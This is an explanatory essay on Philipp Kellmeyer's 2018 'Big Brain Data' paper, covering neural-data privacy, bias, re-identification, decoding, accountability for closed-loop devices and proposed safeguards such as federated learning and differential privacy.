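# Philipp Kellmeyer's "Big Brain Data" paper on the responsible use of brain data

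## What the paper argues and what it means by big brain data

*Big Brain Data* (2018) is an open-access article in the journal *Neuroethics* by Philipp Kellmeyer, a neurologist who also works on the ethics of brain research. It concerns what may follow when hospitals, laboratories and companies collect many people's brain recordings and analyse them by computer. Kellmeyer defines "big brain data" as the large-scale recording, collection and analysis of individuals' brain data with medical and consumer devices.

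In his conclusion, Kellmeyer says his main concerns are "the uncontrolled collection of brain data from vulnerable individuals" and unregulated trade in those data. He does not object to the technology itself. An electrode cap that helps a paralysed patient spell words may pick up much the same signals as one sold by a games company. In his view, the danger depends on who keeps the recordings and what they are free to do with them.

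Kellmeyer's argument rests on three trends that he expects to converge. The first is big data, the storing of very large amounts of information to find patterns nobody has yet noticed. The second is machine learning, meaning programs that adapt their behaviour to the data they receive instead of following fully fixed instructions. The third is the arrival of wearable devices that record brain activity outside the clinic. Kellmeyer points out that the growing volume of data would be of little use without the algorithms, which work poorly when data are scarce. Consumer devices would supply more brain recordings than any hospital could.

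In 2018 the consumer part of big brain data was mostly a forecast. Kellmeyer wrote that large-scale recording by wearables did not yet exist, though many companies were developing the devices. *Privacy Challenges to the Democratization of Brain Data* (Minielly, Hrincu and Illes, 2020) described wearables that record brain signals as readily available to buy. That confirms the forecast about the products but does not show how much data the sellers were gathering.

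Kellmeyer briefly defines artificial intelligence, big data, machine learning and deep learning, but he never defines brain data. His examples include electrical recordings, brain scans and the inferences that software draws from them. On this broad reading, brain data are recordings of a person's brain structure or activity, plus anything computed from them. In laws and later reports, the same thing is often called "neural data".

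### The author and the kind of paper he wrote

In 2018 Kellmeyer worked at the Epilepsy Center of the neurosurgery department at the University Medical Center Freiburg. He also belonged to BrainLinks-BrainTools, a Freiburg research cluster for neurotechnology, and to the Institute for Biomedical Ethics and the History of Medicine in Zurich. The biographical note to a later article, Kellmeyer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Basic and Clinical Neuroscience*, describes him as working on a device to restore communication in severely paralysed patients. So he was writing about the kind of machines he and his colleagues were building, and the cluster's grant helped fund the paper. He has been junior professor for Responsible AI and Digital Health at Mannheim since September 2023 and still heads a laboratory in Freiburg, according to the University of Mannheim's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Philipp Kellmeyer,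 M.Phil*.

The journal received the manuscript on 5 February 2018, accepted it on 11 May and published it online on 19 May. The article was later included in volume 14 (pages 83–98), which is dated 2021, so some citations give 2018 and others 2021. The earlier date is more informative because the paper reflects what Kellmeyer knew about the technology by spring 2018.

The paper is a normative overview, meaning that it discusses what people ought to do about a development. It contains no experiment, survey or new data set. Kellmeyer promises a comprehensive overview in the introduction, but some pages later he calls his selection "neither particularly comprehensive" nor representative of anything beyond his current personal interests. He says he picked topics by the likely impact of the technology, and that no shared ethical theory connects them.

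Kellmeyer did not search the literature by any stated procedure, so a topic's absence from the paper does not indicate how important it is, and his examples cannot show how often a harm occurs. Readers therefore have to judge each argument by its premises. That applies to his discussions of privacy and control over one's own choices, which take up much of the paper, to the safeguards he proposes, and to two concerns about research itself, discussed below.

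### How software reads a brain signal

Most of the consumer devices Kellmeyer has in mind use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, but the signal is poor. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, note that activity unrelated to the task often affects the recording more strongly than the activity researchers want to measure.

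A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands for a computer, speller, robot or prosthesis. People with severe paralysis had used BCIs to communicate, draw pictures and steer robots well before 2018. A closed-loop device also responds in real time to what it measures. For instance, an epilepsy implant might detect an approaching seizure and send a small current into the cortex to stop it. The loop is closed because the implant then measures the brain activity that its current has changed.

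All these devices depend on decoding, which means inferring from a brain signal what a person perceives, intends or feels. Developers usually build decoders with supervised learning, in which people supply examples labeled with the right answers. In Kellmeyer's example, a program trains on brain scans that a radiologist has marked as normal or abnormal, then classifies new scans.

For EEG, each trial is a pair (*X*, *y*). *X* is a table of voltages with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment in time, and *y* is a label, such as "left hand" or "feet". The decoder is a function *f*(*X*; θ) that takes the table and returns a label, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ to make the outputs match the known labels as closely as possible. The decoder is then judged on how well it labels new trials.

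Deep learning uses a function with many layers, each transforming the output of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the type that matters here, the early layers slide small filters across the recording. As *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) explains, training calculates how much each weight in the filters contributed to the error and shifts the weights to reduce it. After many rounds, the filters respond to patterns that help tell the labels apart, and nobody has to specify those patterns beforehand.

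### The benefits Kellmeyer grants

Kellmeyer thinks an honest weighing of risks has to begin with what patients could gain. He lists programs that detect the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's disease, predict how a tumour will respond to chemotherapy or distinguish typical from atypical Parkinson's syndromes. In psychiatry, he cites work on predicting the outcome of psychosis and whether depression will persist. Most of these applications use images, the kind of data on which deep learning had its early successes.

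Kellmeyer's EEG example is a study by Schirrmeister and others. Schirrmeister and several of the co-authors worked at the same Freiburg epilepsy centre and in the same research cluster as Kellmeyer. The study tested whether a deep network could decode executed or imagined movements from nearly raw EEG. It compared the network with an established method, filter bank common spatial patterns, in which researchers choose the type of signal feature in advance. That method splits the signal into frequency bands, finds the combinations of electrodes whose signal power best separates the movements, and passes the results to a classifier. The network learned the features and the classification together.

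Averaged over two data sets, the deep network labelled 84.0% of trials correctly and the established method 82.1%. Guessing among the four classes would give about 25%. The small gap between the methods shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the lowest frequencies so that eye movements could not help with classification. A shallower network still clearly outperformed the established method in that test, but a much deeper one, with 31 layers, did worse than the established method. The deep network matched a competition-winning technique without using hand-made features.

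Schirrmeister and colleagues also checked what the network had learned by altering the strength of individual frequencies in the recordings and watching how its predictions changed. The network relied on frequency bands and regions of the scalp that earlier research had tied to movement. This gave some reassurance that it was using brain signals rather than artifacts of the recording.

The result has held up well historically. *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface* (2025) calls convolutional networks the most common deep-learning design for EEG-based interfaces. These networks also remain opaque. In *What does my network learn?* (2025), Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues write that high performance on EEG often means giving up knowledge of which features a network uses.

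The Freiburg study also shows how much data these methods need. Image-recognition networks train on millions of pictures, while the two main EEG data sets held 288 and roughly 880 trials per person. To get more training examples, the researchers cut each trial into many overlapping windows. Both of Kellmeyer's worries about research arise from where researchers get their data and who has enough.

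### Skewed data and skewed diagnoses

A program that learns from examples also learns their flaws. Kellmeyer defines bias in data science as a systematic skew in the way people collect, annotate or categorise data. He also includes biases in human judgement, such as giving too much weight to recent or memorable events, because people choose and label the training data. Programmers and users can add their own biases.

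Kellmeyer gives the example of a neural network that detects skin cancer. If its makers trained it mostly on pictures of light-skinned people, it might perform worse on dark skin, which would introduce an unintended ethnic bias into the diagnostic procedure. Earlier in the paper, he lists this kind of software among the successes, with accuracy at the level of dermatologists. Both can be true, because average accuracy can be high even if the network performs poorly on a group that the test images barely include.

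In 2018 this case was hypothetical. Kellmeyer supports it by citing *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering and colleagues, 2017), a comment in *Nature* that he co-wrote. Its passage on bias covers job adverts that Google showed to women and scores that wrongly predicted reoffending by black defendants, but does not mention skin cancer.

The evidence came later, in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), which introduced a set of clinical images with diverse skin tones and diagnoses confirmed by pathology, and tested existing programs on them. The programs' ROC-AUC, the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 29 to 40 percent lower than in their original tests. Some of that drop might occur with any unfamiliar images. But the fuller version, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse,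 curated clinical image set* (2022), found that the limitations were particularly marked for dark skin and uncommon diseases, as we would expect from Kellmeyer's reasoning.

It is less clear how far this applies to brain data. An EEG decoder or a scan classifier trained on a narrow group of people could fail in the same way, but Kellmeyer gives no example of one that did. He also treats unrepresentative sampling and biased labelling as one problem, though they need different remedies. More varied images would help make up for the missing dark-skinned patients, but a larger collection labelled by the same people would repeat their biases. Kellmeyer was more pessimistic about biased labelling in his 2019 article, where he wrote that attempts to train people out of their biases had mostly failed and that there was no straightforward computational cure either.

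### Fields with little data

Kellmeyer also worries that if deep learning works best with plentiful data, whole research programmes in neuroscience might move to data-rich topics just to make full use of the method. He compares this to how cell biologists were moving towards work with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Research on rare diseases and research in countries with little digital infrastructure would then lose out. He leaves open whether these areas will lose money and talent or whether funding agencies will compensate.

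Large studies of the scientific literature now offer evidence on this, though none isolates neuroscience. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, including biology and medicine. They mapped the papers so that similar subjects lay close together, then measured how wide an area different batches of papers covered. At the median, batches that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller area, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. The availability of data appeared to be a major factor in where researchers adopted AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no bearing on it.

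Individual scientists also have a reason to work on topics where data is plentiful. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues found that this advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers.

This is good evidence that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful, but weaker evidence that it draws researchers and funding away from other fields. Papers using AI made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could cluster tightly even if nobody had left a data-poor field. Showing that other fields had lost out would require tracking grants and people over time.

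*When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields from 1960 to 2024, also found that AI-based research is more concentrated in a few topics, and that it is cited and retracted more often. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI use is associated with greater novelty and citation impact. These results need not conflict, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way while many others do the same on neighbouring questions. Kellmeyer was concerned with how widely research as a whole is spread across topics.

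Part of Kellmeyer's premise is now out of date, however. In 2018 he wrote that advanced machine learning was much less effective when data were scarce, as with rare diseases. Newer systems partly overcome this limit by drawing on existing written knowledge. *AI agents in clinical practice*, an evidence map from July 2026, reports that a system called DeepRare reached 70.6% accuracy across 3,604 patients with rare diseases. DeepRare combines a patient's symptoms and genetic variants with guidelines and genomic databases, so it does not need thousands of earlier cases of each disease.

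The evidence is still mixed. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found that language models still did worse than traditional software at diagnosing rare diseases. For autoimmune diseases of the brain and spinal cord, the review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* predicts that models with broad prior training will reduce the need for large labelled data sets but not remove it. Better diagnosis also does not by itself address Kellmeyer's fear that research into the causes or treatment of rare diseases would run short of money.

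## The risks to privacy and to control over one's own choices

Kellmeyer's worry about privacy rests on four claims, some much better supported than others. Stored brain data can leak or be stolen. Someone who combines the data with other records may work out whose they are. This is easier with brain recordings than with most data because, like genomes, they differ from person to person. And better decoding will reveal thoughts and feelings that the person never showed in their behaviour.

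Kellmeyer notes that stored brain data can be exposed by accidental releases, break-ins or a rogue employee who sells the files, though he concedes that any electronic patient record runs the same risks. Others can also get the data without stealing it. *Recommendations for Responsible Development and Application of Neurotechologies* (Goering, Klein and colleagues, 2021), which Kellmeyer co-wrote, reports that headset makers such as Emotiv and NeuroSky set up app stores where most apps had unrestricted access to users' raw EEG.

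Attackers might also target the device. Kellmeyer thinks BCIs are probably as vulnerable as heart implants, since researchers remotely accessed a wireless defibrillator with equipment from an ordinary electronics store. An attacker could lock a patient's speller and demand a ransom, or take control of a robotic prosthesis. The analogy is fair for any implant with a wireless link, but he cites no attack on a BCI. Goering and colleagues mention a closer case, a 2012 demonstration of "brain spyware" in which a malicious app extracted confidential information through the user's BCI.

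### Tracing a recording back to a person

Re-identification means linking data stripped of names back to the person they came from. Head scans are vulnerable to this because they include the face. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this risk in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*. Software compared photographs with faces rebuilt from the MRI scans of 182 people. Free software found the right person in up to 59% of cases, and commercial systems did so in 92 to 98%.

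But in that test, every scan had a matching photograph in the pool. A second study they cite used scans with the face removed and modelled larger pools. Accuracy was 9.6% with 157 candidates, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000, though the last figure is still about 260 times better than guessing.

Kellmeyer's comparison of brain data with genomes depends on the "brain fingerprint". The best-known study of it, by Finn and colleagues in 2015, used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow as a stand-in for brain activity. The method divides the brain into regions, averages the signal in each one and calculates how strongly the signals in every pair of regions rise and fall together. These correlations form the person's connectivity profile.

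The procedure takes a person's profile from one session and finds the profile from another session that correlates with it most strongly. *Spine-prints* reports that this identified the right person up to 95% of the time among 126 people lying at rest, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 54% and 87% when people were doing tasks in the scanner.

Later work strengthened the finding. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, used about 3,300 scans and found that as few as 40 of 64,620 connections could identify a person. No particular connections were necessary, and even small random samples worked, so deleting a few distinctive connections would not prevent identification. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* found the same effect in a group of 483 adults aged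 18 to 89. Brain connections are a less permanent identifier than a genome, however, because accuracy depends on how long the scans last and how far apart in time they are.

All these studies match one scan to another scan. To get a name, an attacker needs a second recording that already has a name on it. Pernet and colleagues therefore separate "singling out", which means telling one person's data from everyone else's, from re-identification. They complain that researchers often use the word "identification" for both. Their experts rated 34 types of data on a scale from 1 (low likelihood) to 5 (high), including these:

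| Type of data | Re-identification | Singling out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw MRI or CT scan of the head | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| The same with the face removed | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Connectivity profile from functional MRI | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| EEG power spectrum (signal strength at each frequency) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Raw EEG | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Small panels judged only the raw head scans to be identifiable. Four people discussed the EEG ratings, and many of the panellists work in a field whose researchers want to share their data. But they gave the low scores mainly because hardly any public databases link names to brain recordings, which is a good reason. The age and postcode stored with a scan may well reveal more about who someone is than the scan does.

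A company that sells headsets, however, can build such a database, linking every recording to a customer account. The experts' reassurance is therefore weakest in the consumer market, which Kellmeyer expected to supply most of the data. *NeuroPriv* (2026), a study of wearable EEG, treats the signal as a biometric that would let companies track someone across services even after removing other identifiers. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk by making EEG much harder to re-identify while keeping it useful for classifying sleep stages. But *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) warns that attackers can still identify people from parts of the signal that its own defence does not cover.

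### What pooling brain data means now

Consumer devices already record millions of users a day, according to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about brain foundation models, general-purpose systems that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled recordings. During training, developers hide a short stretch of a recording, and the model predicts it from what comes before and after. Developers can then adapt the model to a specific job with few labelled examples.

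A conventional epilepsy detector might train on about 80 hours of EEG. BrainWave, one of the new models, trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings from the scalp and from inside the skull. Developers get this much data by combining largely unrelated collections. A common source is an archive from Temple University Hospital, with seizure recordings from over 14,000 patients in the early 2000s. Emotiv, a headset company, trained a model on that archive together with its proprietary data, a use the patients could hardly have expected.

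Hanley and colleagues discuss membership inference, an attack that tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. They imagine a woman who buys a headband from a company and once gave recordings to an epilepsy study. They ask whether the company, if it trained a model on both the study's archive and its customers' data, could discover that she took part in the study and so may have epilepsy. Nobody has demonstrated this attack on a brain foundation model, though researchers have demonstrated it on other neuroimaging models and on EEG classifiers.

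The company in this example would not need to attack its own model, because it holds both sets of recordings and could compare them directly. It would still have to match recordings made on different hardware and perhaps twenty years apart, which is much harder than matching two sessions from the same laboratory. Membership inference is more useful to an outsider who has access only to the finished model. An outsider might also get the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, as happens with language models. Hanley and colleagues expect brain models to memorise some recordings but do not know whether anyone could extract them.

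Trade in brain data could spread all these risks. Many consumer companies reserve the right to share de-identified data with third parties, and some may keep data after users delete their accounts.

### Decoding with and without the person's help

Kellmeyer's most alarming claim is that decoding brain data will open up the "hitherto closed off sanctum" of thoughts and feelings. Goering and colleagues explain that this would differ from other leaks because a brain signal bypasses the control people usually have over what they say and, to some extent, over what their faces show.

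The impressive results in decoding speech come from people who cooperate, and they don't show that a headband could read a stranger's thoughts. Hanley and colleagues report that BCIs now decode intended typing and speech with speed and accuracy that were once unimaginable. They cite a 2025 study by Kunz and colleagues of inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, in the motor cortex. Inner speech is close to what Kellmeyer wants to protect. But these systems need extensive training on each user's own brain activity. One decoder that reconstructed language from non-invasive recordings took 16 hours to calibrate for a single person, and the Freiburg EEG decoder needed hundreds of trials from each participant.

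Hanley and colleagues think foundation models could cut calibration time to minutes. If they are right, the effort decoding takes will protect people less than it does today.

Detecting disease requires much less help from the person than decoding their thoughts. After developers adapted BrainWave to detect seizures with data from a hospital in Brno, it worked on different patients and equipment at the Mayo Clinic in the United States without further training. It needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. So a company could in principle search a player's EEG recordings from a game for signs of illness without the player doing anything. This may not work well yet, because consumer EEG is noisier than hospital EEG. Still, covert decoding seems likely to threaten people's medical privacy sooner than the privacy of their thoughts.

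### The locked-in patient and her spelling logs

Kellmeyer illustrates the privacy problem with an imagined patient who has locked-in syndrome, a severe paralysis caused by damage to the brainstem. She talks through a BCI speller that uses deep learning, and its logs hold everything she has spelled. She might not mind if a stranger read her asking a nurse to adjust the bed, but she might object strongly if anyone read a conversation with her husband about her fear of death. Kellmeyer asks whether the logs should be kept behind her password, deleted after a set time or never created, just as ordinary speech leaves no record.

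Then she develops pneumonia and needs artificial ventilation in an induced coma. Her husband, now her legal representative, refuses further treatment and says this is what she would want. But her doctor remembers her telling him a couple of weeks earlier to do everything possible in any emergency. Kellmeyer does not say whether a judge may demand the logs.

Every rule for storing the logs creates a problem in this case. If no logs are kept, the judge has only the conflicting accounts of the husband and the doctor. If only the patient knows the password, nobody can open the logs while she is in a coma, which is when they matter. If the court can read everything, it may go through her most private conversations to find one exchange about treatment.

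She chose to tell her doctor what she wanted, so a judge who reads the text of that exchange intrudes on her much as he would by reading a letter. The underlying brain recordings may contain reactions that she never meant to share with anyone. A judge could demand the text without the recordings.

Even the text may not show exactly what the patient wanted to say. In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (2016), Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues point out that a speller's algorithm may choose some letters to improve speed and accuracy. They suggest giving the patient final approval of the text. A log of sentences she approved would be much better evidence of her wishes than a log of the program's output.

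Kellmeyer uses the term *mens mea* for what such recordings might expose, the mind as a protected sanctum of thoughts and feelings. He models the term on *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that courts look for when deciding whether a defendant is culpable. He asks whether people have a right, perhaps an inalienable one, not to have their mental states decoded, and whether protecting them would require a new human right or only existing law.

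Kellmeyer then notes that his own idea runs into difficulty if a defendant wants his mental states decoded. Lawyers already use brain scans, mostly to show damage that might lessen a client's guilt, and decoded mental states could serve the same purpose. An inalienable right, which its holder cannot give up, would deny the defendant that evidence. If people could waive the right, the defendant could use the evidence, but one who refused decoding might then seem to be hiding something. Kellmeyer does not choose between the two kinds of right. He also asks whether opaque deep-learning decoders meet the Daubert standard, a test US courts use for admitting scientific evidence.

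The decoding Kellmeyer describes links brain activity to what a person is experiencing at that moment, but a criminal court tries to determine what the defendant intended during the act. A scan after the arrest cannot show this. A recording from a headset the defendant was wearing at the time might come closer, so large-scale collection could create evidence that both prosecutors and defendants would want.

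### The headset and the social media feed

Kellmeyer's other main concern is people's control over their own choices. He imagines a wearable EEG headset connected to a computer and a cloud server. The system uses deep learning to analyse the wearer's brain activity continuously and adjusts her social media feed in response. She cannot see how it classifies her signals. If she likes what appears, the system may have detected her preferences, or its biases may have shaped them. Kellmeyer asks whether her own opinions and desires would become hard to distinguish from the system's guesses as she and the system keep adapting to each other.

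An anonymous reviewer objected that people always adapt to their surroundings, and that advertising, for instance, changed tastes long before deep learning. Kellmeyer replies that older advertising aimed at the average customer, while the new systems tailor themselves to one individual and keep adjusting as she changes. He adds that a closed-loop implant can stimulate the brain in real time. Recommendation algorithms also reduce the chance encounters with unusual things that help people change their minds.

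Individual tailoring and the loss of chance encounters are problems with any good recommender system. Kellmeyer's examples are targeted advertising and online shops, which don't need brain data. Direct stimulation is specific to neurotechnology, but the imagined headset only changes what is on a screen, as any website can. His strongest reply therefore supports a worry about implants but gives little reason to worry about the headset.

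An ordinary feed learns largely from what people do, and a user can decide not to click. A headset might detect a brief interest that she would rather ignore, and the feed could then show her more of what prompted it. She would lose one of her few ways of refusing. This would require decoding good enough to give the company information that her clicks do not, and consumer EEG may be too noisy for that.

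Goering and colleagues are more cautious than Kellmeyer was in 2018. They write that neurotechnology's threats to identity, agency and privacy are "not unique or exceptional", and point out that researchers have implanted false childhood memories using only words and pictures. They expect brain devices to be more precise and effective than conversation, but also easier to regulate, because a device is a distinct intrusion and people can insist on giving consent first. Consent given in advance works better for an operation than for a feed that changes a little every minute.

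### Who answers for a device that decides

Kellmeyer and colleagues call it an "accountability gap" when a partly autonomous device causes harm and no one is clearly answerable. Their main example is the seizure-stopping implant. If an engineer has fixed in advance how it responds to each pattern of brain activity, it has no more autonomy than a thermostat. If it learns its own responses from the patient's data, the engineer can no longer fully predict what it will do. If it then misses a seizure and someone gets hurt, the patient, the programmer, the company and the regulator all played some part, but none of them chose the device's response.

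Kellmeyer and colleagues compare this with implanted heart defibrillators. In observational studies, up to 13% of patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm misread their heart rhythm. A patient cannot stop a shock, so she is not to blame for its consequences. Kellmeyer and colleagues see value in keeping an epilepsy patient "in the loop", for example with a traffic light that shows her risk of a seizure. This gives her more control but also more responsibility. If she climbs a ladder when the light is red, an accident may be partly her fault.

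The gap may be less puzzling than it sounds. "Big Brain Data" mentions the reply that engineers decide how much freedom to give a device and remain accountable for that choice. On this view, unpredictability is a known hazard of the product, and the law could make the manufacturer pay for the damage. The defibrillator example does not depend on machine learning, since a fixed algorithm can also misread a heartbeat. Patients need liability to be settled before harm occurs.

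### What patients report

A device much like the traffic light already existed. In an Australian trial, surgeons placed electrodes on the brains of 15 people with epilepsy that drugs did not control. An algorithm fitted to each patient predicted seizures, and a handheld unit displayed the warnings. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the patients. Four felt more confident and in control, and one of these said of the implant, "with this device I found myself". A fifth ignored the warnings. The sixth said the device was always beeping and red. She felt she had lost control and became depressed, though she had been depressed before and had never really seen herself as an epileptic.

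Being in the loop therefore does not guarantee a feeling of control. The woman who became depressed had all the information the device could give her, and that information made her feel ill all the time. The traffic-light argument raises a separate problem for the patient who ignored the warnings, who might be held responsible for any accident the device had predicted. A study of six volunteers is too small to show how common either reaction is, and this implant only gave advice and never stimulated the brain.

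Interviews also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions, which can differ from actual control. Goering and colleagues describe how a "smart" robotic arm might complete a movement by itself while its user believes she is steering it. Similarly, someone using Kellmeyer's headset might feel that she is choosing freely while the feed makes more and more of her choices.

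Newer devices do stimulate in response to brain activity. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* tested deep-brain electrodes whose current adjusts to a brain rhythm linked to the disease. Eight patients spent two weeks on this adaptive mode and two on constant stimulation. As a group, they reported better well-being on the adaptive mode, though only three improved significantly as individuals. Six chose to keep the adaptive mode. The patients knew which mode they were on, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings. The study measured well-being and movement but not the sense of agency. The device also follows preset thresholds, so it is more like the thermostat than the learning machine behind the accountability gap.

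Studies of deep brain stimulation in general have examined patients' control over the stimulation and their sense of self. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review of interview studies, lists one in which researchers asked 52 Parkinson's patients how much control they wanted over their stimulation. For *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, researchers interviewed six patients and five caregivers before the operation and again nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness. But Goering and colleagues quote a patient who could no longer tell what was herself, what was the depression and what was the stimulator.

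Severe depression had already changed how the six patients saw themselves, so a device that relieved it could restore some of what they had lost. A healthy person who buys a headset for entertainment has no such loss, so the patients' good experiences are a poor guide to hers.

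## The safeguards and rules the paper proposes

Kellmeyer asks legislators to make only a few measures compulsory. Makers of clinical and consumer devices would have to protect the hardware, encrypt data on the device and end to end during transfer, and provide ways to audit the data trail, the record of who has handled the data. He also discusses federated learning, differential privacy, blockchain and data banks, but does not ask for a law on any of them. He is mostly tentative about consent, suggesting that companies should have an incentive, and perhaps a duty, to improve their terms.

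Kellmeyer worries about the cloud servers that store and analyse brain data in bulk, because they are much harder to secure than a personal device. As an example of how secure a personal device can be, he notes that the FBI paid $1.3 million to get into a single locked iPhone.

The compulsory measures mainly protect brain data from theft. If a headset encrypts a recording on its way to the company's server, the company can still read, keep and sell it. Yet Kellmeyer says he most fears uncontrolled collection and trade. Of the compulsory measures, only the audit trail addresses these, and it would reveal a sale but not forbid it.

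### Training a model without collecting the recordings

Kellmeyer calls federated learning "particularly ingenious". It trains a shared model while each person's recordings stay on their own device. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, describe the usual procedure. A server sends every device the current model, with its adjustable numbers θ. Each device runs the model on its own data and calculates a gradient, which lists how much the error would change if each number in θ rose slightly. It sends back the gradient and keeps the data. In the simplest version, the server then averages the gradients and takes a small step that should reduce the error:

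θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here g₁ to g_K are the gradients from K devices and η is the step size. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

The gradient a device shares depends on the data that produced it, so Kellmeyer's description of the device as sharing only "non-personalized" inferences is too generous. For example, a single layer might multiply an input *x* by weights *W* and add constants *b*. For one training example, the gradient for the weight *W*ᵢⱼ is δᵢ·*x*ⱼ, where δᵢ measures the error at output *i*, and the gradient for the constant *b*ᵢ is δᵢ. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives *x*ⱼ, so anyone who sees the update can recover the input exactly if δᵢ is not zero.

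Deeper networks take more effort to attack. An attacker can start with a random guess at the input, calculate the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until its gradient resembles the real one. Geiping and colleagues reconstructed high-resolution images from gradients, even with fully trained networks. Averaging the gradients over several images did not protect the user.

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found earlier attacks impractical when devices also update the running averages that many networks use to rescale their signals, but then built an attack that worked in that setting. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, calculated training samples directly from the gradients of convolutional layers, which many EEG decoders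 use.

There is little direct evidence about gradient inversion on EEG. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, list it among the threats to BCIs, but they rely on general research into machine-learning security. Mathematically, the method works on EEG voltages as well as on pictures. An attacker would still have to decode the stolen EEG, though, whereas the content of a stolen picture is visible at once. But a company running the server may know which customer's headset sent each update.

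The paper that Kellmeyer cites for federated learning offers a partial remedy that he does not discuss. This is secure aggregation, in which the server can recover only the sum of many users' updates. Kellmeyer describes a device that analyses the recording and sends off some conclusions, which is closer to the set-up in *NeuroPriv*, where a wearable releases a compact set of EEG features. Those features can also reveal private attributes unrelated to the task, so the researchers transform them before release.

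### What differential privacy can and cannot do

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of an analysis. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two data sets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised analysis *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

At ε = 0.1, including a person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.72. If an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman took part in an epilepsy study, a published result could raise that estimate to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, or about 73% at ε = 1.

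The protection comes from random noise. If a company publishes how many of its users show signs of epilepsy, one person can change the count by no more than 1. Noise that shifts the count by 10 on average gives ε = 0.1. An error of 10 hardly matters among a million users, but it could ruin a study of 40 patients with a rare disease. Brain recordings are harder to protect because someone who wears a headset every night contributes thousands of stretches of EEG, and the noise has to hide all of them together.

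Kellmeyer suggests using blockchain and differential privacy for the "granular auditing and tracking of brain data". A blockchain could help because it is a shared log that is hard to alter. Differential privacy adds noise to limit what a result discloses, but it doesn't record who used the data, so it can't be used for auditing or tracking. If the company adds noise only when it publishes results, it still holds all the raw recordings. Devices could instead add noise to their federated-learning updates, which would reduce the leak described above but make the model less accurate.

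Kellmeyer also considers data banks, companies that would specialise in security and act as intermediaries between people and those who want their brain data. Users would then not have to trust one technology company with both their data and its security. He thinks the idea deserves study but worries that it would encourage the privatisation and commodification of health data. The worry is reasonable, because a bank that charges for access earns more when it sells access to more buyers.

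### Consent, and what companies offered

Many online services collect personal data unless the user objects. Kellmeyer suggests they should have to ask first, especially for brain data. He is clearly proposing a move from opt-out to opt-in, although at one point he confuses the two and lists a default "opt-in" policy as an obstacle. He also wants terms that people can understand and accept piece by piece. Users and patients should have a right to know when they are dealing with an intelligent system, who trained it and on what data.

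That last right would help people who buy a headset more than the people whose recordings trained its software. A notice to the company's customers would not reach the epilepsy patients whose hospital EEGs were used to train its commercial model.

In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) audited the policies of 30 companies for the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group that Yuste chairs. They looked for devices that recorded neural data and were available to consumers without a health professional. Two researchers coded each document separately, and a third settled disagreements. They also wrote to every company up to three times, and 11 replied.

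| What the company's documents provide | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A privacy policy that covers the device | 22 |
| Any explicit mention of neural data | 13 |
| A commitment to meaningful notice of policy changes | 10 |
| A right to withdraw consent, at least in some circumstances | 16 |
| A right to delete data | 14 |
| Any mention of encryption | 6 |
| A commitment to report security breaches to customers | 5 |
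| A statement that the company does not sell data | 4 |

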